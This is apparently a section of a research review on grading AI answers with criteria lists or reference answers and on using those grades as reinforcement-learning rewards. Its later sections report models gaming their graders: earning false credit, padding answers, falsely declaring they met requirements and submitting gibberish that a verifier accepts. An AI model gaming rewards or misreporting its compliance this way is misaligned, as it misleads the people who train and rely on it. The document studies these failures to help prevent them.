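In one example, a user wanted Java code to convert every possible SQL query into the format of the MongoDB database. The human-written list required the response to acknowledge that covering all cases is unrealistic and to say which ones it handled. The generated list instead required particular software libraries, which led the grader to reject a response that was honest about its limits and accept one that falsely claimed to handle everything. Another user asked what 120,000 would grow to in 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human-written list rewarded asking for the rate,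 while the generated one rewarded correct arithmetic with an invented rate.

The generated lists did worst on safety, where the human-written lists specified when a response should refuse. Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly on 25.3% of the safety pairs with lists it had written using one method, and on 91.3% with the human-written lists.

The gap is probably smaller on ordinary responses, because Zhang and colleagues chose pairs that models had misjudged or in which the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident. That also explains why, without a list, two graders did worse than guessing. Even with the human lists, graders got at least about 15% of the pairs wrong. In one case, a grader noted that a response lacked the complete code the list required, but chose it anyway because its explanation was better.

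A review, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), concludes from such results that a sufficiently poor list is worse than none. The database example shows how that can happen, but in RubricBench every grader did somewhat better on average with its own list than with no list. Those results support the weaker conclusion that generated lists help much less than human ones.

Models write better criteria lists when they have more information to work from. In *RubricRAG* (2026), a model's lists for health and research questions bore little resemblance to human ones when it had no examples, but came closer when it saw lists for similar questions.

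A newer method tests each list on actual responses. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 draft five lists per question and kept the one that best separated GPT-5.1's responses from those of the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. They then added missing criteria and removed any that the weaker model met clearly more often than GPT-5.1 did. They used the finished lists to rank responses by eight other models and compared each ranking with the one from an expert's list. The average rank correlation across four benchmarks was 0.43, compared with 0.36 for single drafts. On RubricBench, the lists gave the preferred response the higher score in 59.8% of the pairs whose scores clearly differed, so the method hasn't closed the gap there.

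Criteria lists written by experts have faults too. Tkachenko and colleagues excluded one benchmark's chemistry questions because some of the experts' criteria were vague or inconsistent about numerical precision. They also found that the human-written answers in HealthBench scored poorly on the benchmark's own physician-written criteria. The answers may be weak, or the criteria may require more than a physician would normally write. Either way, a grader could reach quite different verdicts depending on whether it received the answers or the criteria.

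### Graders that write their own criteria for factual tasks

In *RubricBench*, models wrote a new list of criteria for every instruction. Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026), in *Learning to Judge*, instead had five models write criteria for each type of task and then score responses with them. The tasks were chat replies, dialogue, news summaries and summaries of biomedical papers. The models usually wrote five to eight criteria per task, such as coherence, relevance and accuracy.

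The researchers measured how closely the models' scores agreed when all the models used criteria written by the same model. Their measure, the intraclass correlation, is 1 for perfect agreement and near 0 for none. With criteria written by Llama 3.3 70B, agreement was between 0.73 and 0.81 for dialogue but never above 0.19 for biomedical summaries. With GPT-4o's criteria, agreement was 0.16 for accuracy and 0.00 for the use of terminology.

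The low agreement makes sense, because a generic criterion such as "accuracy" doesn't give a grader the biomedical facts it needs, no matter who wrote the criterion. When the models used the dataset's human-written criteria, their scores correlated with human scores at only −0.09 to 0.30 for biomedical summaries, compared with 0.77 to 0.82 for dialogue. The results therefore show that generic criteria work poorly on specialised material, but not that the models' criteria were worse than the human ones.

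### Building a reference from many attempts

If no person has written a reference, a model can try to build one that is better than its usual answer. In *Compute as Teacher* (Jayalath, Goel and colleagues, 2026), a model answered each question eight times. A copy of the model then combined all eight attempts into one answer, which served as the reference. For mathematics, a program compared each attempt's final answer with the reference. For health questions, the copy turned the reference into at least five yes-or-no criteria, such as "recommends consulting a healthcare provider", and GPT-4o checked each attempt against them. The researchers used the resulting scores for training, and the derived criteria did at least as well as physicians' criteria for two of three small models.

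A combined answer can be better than every attempt if the attempts make different mistakes. One problem defines F(z) = (z + i)/(z − i), starts from z₀ = 1/137 + i, and asks for the result of applying F 2,002 times. Applying F three times returns the starting value, and 2,002 is one more than a multiple of three, so the answer is the same as after one step:

F(z₀) = (1/137 + 2i) / (1/137) = 1 + 274i.

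All eight attempts contained calculation errors. One left an extra 137 in the denominator after a division. The combined answer kept the sound reasoning, corrected the division and was right.

Picking one of the attempts could not have produced that answer. But the combined answer was right and all eight attempts were wrong on only about 1% of the mathematics questions. Most of the benefit came from settling disagreements between right and wrong attempts. With Qwen 3 4B, 86% of the combined answers were correct, compared with 79% for a single attempt and 81% for the most common answer among the eight. With Llama 3.1 8B, combining did no better than taking the most common answer, possibly because a weaker model is worse at resolving the differences.

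Combining attempts can't be expected to help if they all share the same mistake, because nothing in them reveals it. As training went on, the model's attempts became more alike, until the combined answer was little better than a single attempt. The copy also needs several attempts to compare. With only one, accuracy rose from 79% to 80%.

Even the best combined answers were wrong on about one mathematics question in seven, probably the ones the model finds hardest. A reference the grader writes itself has the same weakness, and combining attempts only partly removes it.

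### What each costs to write and check

Writing a reference or criteria list takes less time per response when it is used to grade more responses. Krumdick and colleagues spent about an hour on each finance question, including writing the question itself. They collected six responses per question, so the work took about ten minutes per response. If they had graded 1,000 responses to each question, it would have taken less than four seconds per response.

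Whoever writes a reference has to solve the question. A criteria list takes more work, because its writer also has to decide what matters and anticipate how responses will go wrong. RubricBench needed three people for each list. But a model can turn an existing solution into a list with little extra work, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did for the olympiad proofs.

Checking a model's draft should take less time than writing from scratch. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review generated lists, and say this still saves an enormous amount of time, but don't say how much. The saving probably differs between references and lists. A checker can recompute a short answer in minutes but has to read a long proof carefully. Skimming isn't enough, because many of GPT-4's references for MT-Bench were faulty.

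A reviewer checking a list also has to look for missing criteria. The generated lists in RubricBench missed about half or more of the human criteria, so only deleting bad items would not fix the larger problem. Gemini 3 Flash did well with just two human criteria, so it may be better for the reviewer to write down the two or three most important requirements before reading the draft.

Generating lists also takes computing time. To choose among its five drafts, Rubricon has a small model judge about 20 criteria per draft on eight responses, three times each, which makes roughly 2,500 verdicts per question before any refinement. Each call is cheap, and for a list used to grade thousands of responses, the total may still cost far less than an expert's time.

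### Tasks that no person can solve

If no person can solve a problem, nobody can write a reference answer for it or check a model's draft against a known answer. People might still be able to write criteria, because they can sometimes say what requirements a solution must meet without having one.

Writing criteria for a problem you can't solve is easiest when a solution is easy to test. Suppose nobody has managed to factor a number with several hundred digits. Anyone can still write the criterion "gives two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is this number", and any response that meets it is correct. For other tasks, a writer can at least rule out some bad answers by listing conditions that every good answer must meet, such as agreeing with known measurements.

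The annotators in RubricBench saw only the instructions, yet their criteria lists were far better than the models' own. This shows that people can write useful criteria without seeing a solution. However, the annotators could probably have solved many of the tasks themselves. Their criteria also often concerned what the user needed, such as being told that a request was unrealistic, and people may be able to judge that even when they can't produce the answer.

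The argument against writing criteria without a solution is that they tend to be either too weak or too hard to apply. Requiring a prediction about an untested drug to agree with all known measurements is too weak, because a wrong prediction can also agree with them. "Every step of the proof follows from the earlier ones" is a sound criterion, but the grader still has to check every step, which is most of the work of grading without a list. Ospanov and colleagues noted that this is unsolved even for proofs of olympiad problems, which people can solve.

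Jayalath and colleagues found that even an imperfect solution improves the criteria. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.38 on HealthBench after training on criteria it wrote from its combined answer, compared with 0.34 when it wrote them from the question alone. If neither people nor models can solve a problem, though, the combined answer may be wrong, and responses would then earn credit for repeating its errors.

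Rubricon offers indirect evidence on whether a less capable writer can produce criteria for more capable models. GPT-5.1 wrote the lists used to rank responses from eight models, some of them newer and stronger than GPT-5.1. The rankings agreed moderately with those from expert-written lists. But the eight also included much weaker models, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so the lists may have distinguished weak responses from strong ones without distinguishing among the strong ones. The method also requires knowing which of two models gives better answers, which is hard to establish when nobody can judge the answers.

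Researchers could test this more directly by asking people to write criteria for specialist problems they can't solve, without showing them the solutions, and comparing the resulting grades with those given by specialists who can solve the problems. The graded responses should include convincing wrong answers. If graders using these lists rejected those answers, that would be some reason to trust similar lists on problems the specialists can't solve either.

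## What changes when the grades are used to train a model?

Reinforcement learning turns a grade into a reward by making highly graded responses more likely. Most of the experiments in this section use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes several responses to the same question, and the grader scores each one. The training program then compares each score with the rest of the group:

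advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how widely the group's scores spread. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The adjusted model then writes the next group of responses, and the cycle repeats for hundreds of steps.

When a grader only measures a model, the grader's errors don't affect the model's responses. If the grader wrongly passes an odd kind of response that makes up 0.1% of the total, the average score barely changes. In training, the model earns a reward each time it writes that kind of response, so it writes it more often. Responses that were too rare to notice can become most of what the model writes, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

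Other errors matter less in training than in measurement. If a grader gives every response to a question two points too many, subtracting the group average removes the error. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, o3 marked the proofs more accurately with the marking scheme than with the reference, but ordered them about equally well with either. Much of the scheme's advantage might therefore disappear in training.

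If every response in a group gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that group. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) found that with a sparse reward, only about 6.5% of groups gave a useful signal. A criteria list can help because it gives partial credit.

### Five rewards for the same model

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared reference answers with criteria lists as the basis for rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. The model wrote 16 responses to each question, and GPT-4o-mini graded them.

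For the first reward, the grader marked the response from 1 to 10 without a reference answer or criteria. For the second, it gave the mark by comparing the response with a reference answer. The third reward used four generic criteria with equal weights: whether the response was correct, complete, concise and useful. The last two used task-specific criteria. One was a weighted sum of separate verdicts on the criteria, and the other was a single mark from 1 to 10 based on the whole list.

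GPT-4o wrote the medical lists and o3-mini wrote the science lists, both from reference answers. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The reference answer multiplies his base deficit of 40 by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 780 milliequivalents. It recommends giving only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The criteria require the formula, the figure of 150 and the reason for a partial dose.

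GPT-4o-mini has to work out the dose itself when it grades with the generic criterion that a response "contains correct information". Training with generic criteria produced a weaker model. Gunjal and colleagues explain that such criteria miss what each question requires and the common mistakes in answering it.

A list can also contain more than the reference it came from. For a question about boric acid, the reference is a single sentence saying that the acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. The list also requires an explanation based on the polarity of the two liquids, among other things. The criteria may therefore help partly because the model that wrote them added knowledge that the grader with only the reference didn't receive.

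The most detailed comparison used about 3,500 HealthBench questions for training and 1,000 others for testing. All three of its criteria rewards used a single overall mark.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, with no grader | 20.4% |
| Mark with neither a reference nor criteria | 23.9% |
| Mark with a reference | 31.7% |
| Mark with criteria a model wrote without references | 32.0% |
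| Mark with criteria people wrote | 34.8% |
| Mark with criteria a model wrote from references | 35.9% |

### How much does the lead over references mean?

The 0.3-point gap between references and criteria written without them is too small to be meaningful. Gunjal and colleagues seem to report the same setting twice, using criteria that o3-mini wrote from references, and the two scores, 35.9% and 37.2%, differ by 1.3 points. When six models wrote criteria without references, the scores ranged from 31.1% to 34.2%, and the lowest was slightly below the 31.7% for references. With this much variation, the 1.1-point lead of the model's criteria over the human ones could also be due to chance.

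The 4.2-point lead of criteria written from references is more convincing, but HealthBench also scores answers with criteria, which gives this method an advantage. A model trained to satisfy criteria lists may have learned to cover many separate points, and HealthBench rewards that even when the user didn't need them all.

HealthBench scores may also understate the benefit of training with references. Tkachenko and colleagues found that HealthBench's human-written answers scored poorly on its own criteria, and here a model that only imitated expert answers scored just 20.4%. If the references had the same weakness, the grader would have rewarded responses for resembling answers that score badly on HealthBench.

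Gunjal and colleagues also tested the models trained on science questions on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. This avoids the bias, because only the chosen option counts. The model trained with the best criteria-based reward scored a relative 7% higher than the model whose grader had neither criteria nor a reference answer, which would turn an accuracy of 35% into about 37.5%. Its lead over the model trained with reference answers was small. The test gives some support for giving graders criteria or a reference answer, but little for preferring criteria.

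An open-ended test can avoid some of the bias if the graders don't see the criteria. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* used two models from different families to score the trained model's answers against reference answers, and the gains from the criteria reward remained.

### Later comparisons disagree

In *ARES*, Li, Bao and colleagues (2026) found the opposite order on HealthBench. They had a model turn web documents into about 100,000 questions, each with a reference answer and a weighted criteria list. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, using Qwen3-32B as the grader and changing only the reward between runs. The table shows the scores on HealthBench and IFEval, the average over all seven tests, and the average without IFEval.

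| Reward | HealthBench | IFEval | All seven tests | Without IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 44.4 | 34.2 | 49.5 | 52.1 |
| Generic criteria | 46.0 | 45.7 | 51.8 | 52.8 |
| Reference | 50.1 | 10.5 | 46.3 | 52.2 |
| Task-specific criteria | 41.5 | 54.9 | 52.7 | 52.3 |

On HealthBench, the model trained with reference answers scored highest and the one trained with task-specific criteria scored lowest, even though HealthBench itself grades with criteria. This may be because Li and colleagues used a weighted sum, while the highest scores in *Rubrics as Rewards* came from an overall mark. They also didn't train on HealthBench questions.

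The task-specific criteria have the best overall average only because of IFEval. Without it, the four rewards' averages are within a point of each other. Li and colleagues say the reference reward collapsed on IFEval because success there depends on following the instructions, not on resembling one answer. Their reference grader scored similarity, so the model may have learned to write in the style of the references regardless of the format the user requested. A grader with different instructions might not have taught it that. In Shi and colleagues' training experiment, where the grader had fuller instructions, references improved open-ended results.

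A third comparison found almost no overall difference. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reward Supervision*, trained Qwen3-8B on science questions with each kind of reward. Its average across six tests rose from 65.9 before training to 69.2 with the reference and 69.6 with criteria based on references. The criteria did better by 1.7 and 1.0 points on two open-ended tests that are scored with criteria, while the reference did better by 1.4 points on GPQA-Diamond. This is consistent with each reward doing best on tests that resemble it.

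The same researchers also used references and criteria without a grader. They showed the material to a copy of the model and trained the original, word by word, to match what the copy would write next. This gave an average of 69.7 with references and 70.6 with criteria. The approach doesn't reduce the material to a single score or give the model a grader to exploit. However, a faulty reference or list could still mislead the copy.

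### One overall mark or a weighted sum?

Gunjal and colleagues got their best results when the grader read the whole list and gave one overall mark, which left the weighting to the grader. They describe fixed weights as brittle and hard to tune. Their fixed weights were 1.0 for every essential item, 0.7 for every important one and 0.3 for every optional one, whatever the question.

A formula also can't correct for a badly worded item. The researchers gave items about common mistakes, which they call pitfalls, a positive weight of 0.9, and say they phrased these items so that meeting one is good. But one item in the published list for the bicarbonate question is "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection", so a positive weight would reward leaving out the warning. A grader reading the whole list could infer the item's purpose. It isn't clear how many lists had this problem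 or whether it affected the result.

The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical model, suggests another reason. Its developers trained the model with both kinds of score. With the weighted sum, final answers grew to about twice the length, and after 200 steps they met 89.6% of the positive criteria, compared with 72.9% with the overall mark. The developers suggest that extra details may eventually stop raising an overall mark, while a sum keeps rising with every criterion met. They still chose the overall mark.

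### When a weak grader gives credit too easily

A rising training score can mean that the answers are improving or that the model is exploiting the reward. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish two forms of exploitation in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The grader may mark criteria as met when they aren't, or the response may meet the criteria and still be poor because the list is incomplete.

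They checked for grading errors by giving the same responses and criteria to a panel of stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). They looked for gaps in the lists by having these models compare responses with and without the criteria.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on about 92% of each.

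Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria for which the model had newly gained credit and calculated what share, by weight, all three panel models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions, so most of the newly gained credit was false by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions.

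The overall scores from the grader and the panel also diverged. On medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. GPT-4o-mini's own score was at or near its highest at the end of training, so it did not reveal that the model had stopped improving. The HealthBench score also rose and then fell, from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200 and down to 27.7% by step 450. With the stronger grader, it reached 31.9% and was still 31.6% at the end.

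This affects the results in *Rubrics as Rewards*, where the grader was also GPT-4o-mini. Its models may have partly learned to get false credit, though they trained for only 300 steps.

The false credit came mostly from ordinary mistakes. GPT-4o-mini accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, treated implied points as stated, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. Each kind of mistake accounted for roughly a third of the cases. GPT-OSS-120B made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many.

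The two graders led to very different results in training, but they scored within four points of each other in a one-off test. On a separate set of responses with verdicts from medical experts, GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 on an average of F1 for passes and fails. The panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, about the same as GPT-OSS-120B, so some of the false credit they found with that grader may have been the panel's own error.

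Training a larger model didn't solve the problem. When the researchers trained versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share of new credit that was false again rose by about 25 percentage points.

They also found a way to tell, without a panel, when to stop training. The model writes answers with the criteria in its prompt, and a program measures how much less likely the model would be to write the same answers without them. This gap should shrink if the model is learning to meet the criteria without being shown them. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

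### When the criteria list leaves things out

The stronger grader reduced false credit, but it couldn't correct the criteria lists. Mahmoud and colleagues compared medical answers from before and after training with GPT-OSS-120B. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when it had the criteria, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't.

The table shows the panel's average ratings without the criteria, on a scale from 1 to 7.

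| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Answers had grown from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The lists encouraged this, because 90.2% of their weight rewarded including something, such as at least three symptoms, and only 8.6% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. It is easier to list the facts an answer should contain than every way it could go wrong. The share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell slightly.

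The judgments without the list weren't neutral either. The instructions named the qualities in the table and told the graders to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. The factual correctness scale also counted errors, so a longer answer could score lower than a shorter one with the same proportion of false claims. No people judged the pairs, so the results don't show how much patients or doctors would have minded the extra length.

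The disagreement was smaller on HealthBench questions. The trained model's score rose from 21.2% to 30.8%, while the panel's overall rating, given without criteria, fell from 4.64 to 4.41. A large gain on HealthBench can therefore come with answers that strong graders rate slightly lower, which weakens the case *Rubrics as Rewards* makes for criteria.

A stronger grader limited the damage. On the researchers' own medical questions, the overall rating given by GPT-5.4 fell by 0.95 points with the stronger grader and by 2.26 with the weaker one. On science questions, it fell by 0.31 and 1.65. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria that penalise specific faults, changing the weights or updating the lists during training, but they didn't test these changes.

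Some models learn to claim that they have met the requirements. In an experiment in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), a model trained with one criteria-based reward ended 133 of 541 answers by declaring that it had complied, up from 10 before training. It also broke 63% of the capitalisation requirements, up from 4%. Models trained with other criteria-based rewards did this far less, so the problem depends on the grader.

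### Graders that have the correct answer

A reference should leave less room for false credit, but models have also learned to exploit graders that had one.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems. A program first used fixed rules to compare each answer with the reference. A small language model, also given the reference, then rechecked the answers the program had rejected. When the second grader was an ordinary model, the trained model averaged 57.3% on six mathematics tests, compared with 55.0% when the program graded alone.

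The researchers then trained the second grader to judge answers better. It recognised 62% of the correct answers that the program had missed, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. But after about 450 steps of training the model with this grader, the reward rose sharply while accuracy, checked independently by GPT-4o, fell. Training then collapsed. The model had learned to submit stray symbols or gibberish instead of solutions, and even its best version averaged only 55.6%.

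Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, investigated why a more accurate grader can be worse for training. Seven graders judged mathematics answers with the reference, and the six whose balanced accuracy the researchers measured scored between 0.93 and 0.99. For each kind of empty answer, the researchers estimated how many undeserved rewards it would earn per training step at the start:

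exposure = responses per step × share of this kind × share of these the grader accepts.

Suppose a model writes 256 responses per training step. If 4% of them are of a kind that the grader wrongly accepts 30% of the time, about 3.1 responses per step get an undeserved reward. If 0.3% are of another kind that the grader wrongly accepts 90% of the time, about 0.7 do. Training should increase the first kind sooner, even though the grader is much worse at rejecting the second.

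To test this, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to produce 14 kinds of empty answer at different rates before GRPO began. The model exploited the grader in 12 of the 33 main runs with planted answers. In all 12, it first exploited the kind with the highest exposure. That kind also had the grader's highest acceptance rate in only 6 of those runs. The graders' ordinary accuracy predicted exploitation worse than guessing would.

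All 12 runs used hard problems, which the model had originally solved only once or twice in eight attempts. Under GRPO's formula, an undeserved reward has a much stronger effect on problems the model can rarely solve, which helps explain this choice. If the grader accepts only one of eight responses, that response has an advantage of about 2.5, compared with only about 0.5 for each accepted response if it accepts six.

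These results show less about ordinary training because the answers were planted. Before the planting, only 19 of the model's 174,760 responses were of these kinds, and the control runs without planted answers showed no exploitation within 300 steps. But Huang and colleagues planted nothing, and their model still began producing such answers after about 450 steps.

The type of grader also matters. When Huang and colleagues trained a model against a grader that gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning, the reward stayed within 0.004 of the outside check throughout. They suggest that written reasoning gives a misleading answer more opportunity to influence the verdict.

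Adding a criterion can also protect a grader that uses references. In experiments for *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, a grader compared an agent's actions with reference actions. The agent learned to fill its actions with increasingly complex code, which led the grader to accept them wrongly. The developers added a general check on style, and the exploitation stopped.

Blocking a known exploit doesn't always work well. When Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a rule that rejected the kind of answer the model had first exploited, the model began exploiting another kind only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs.
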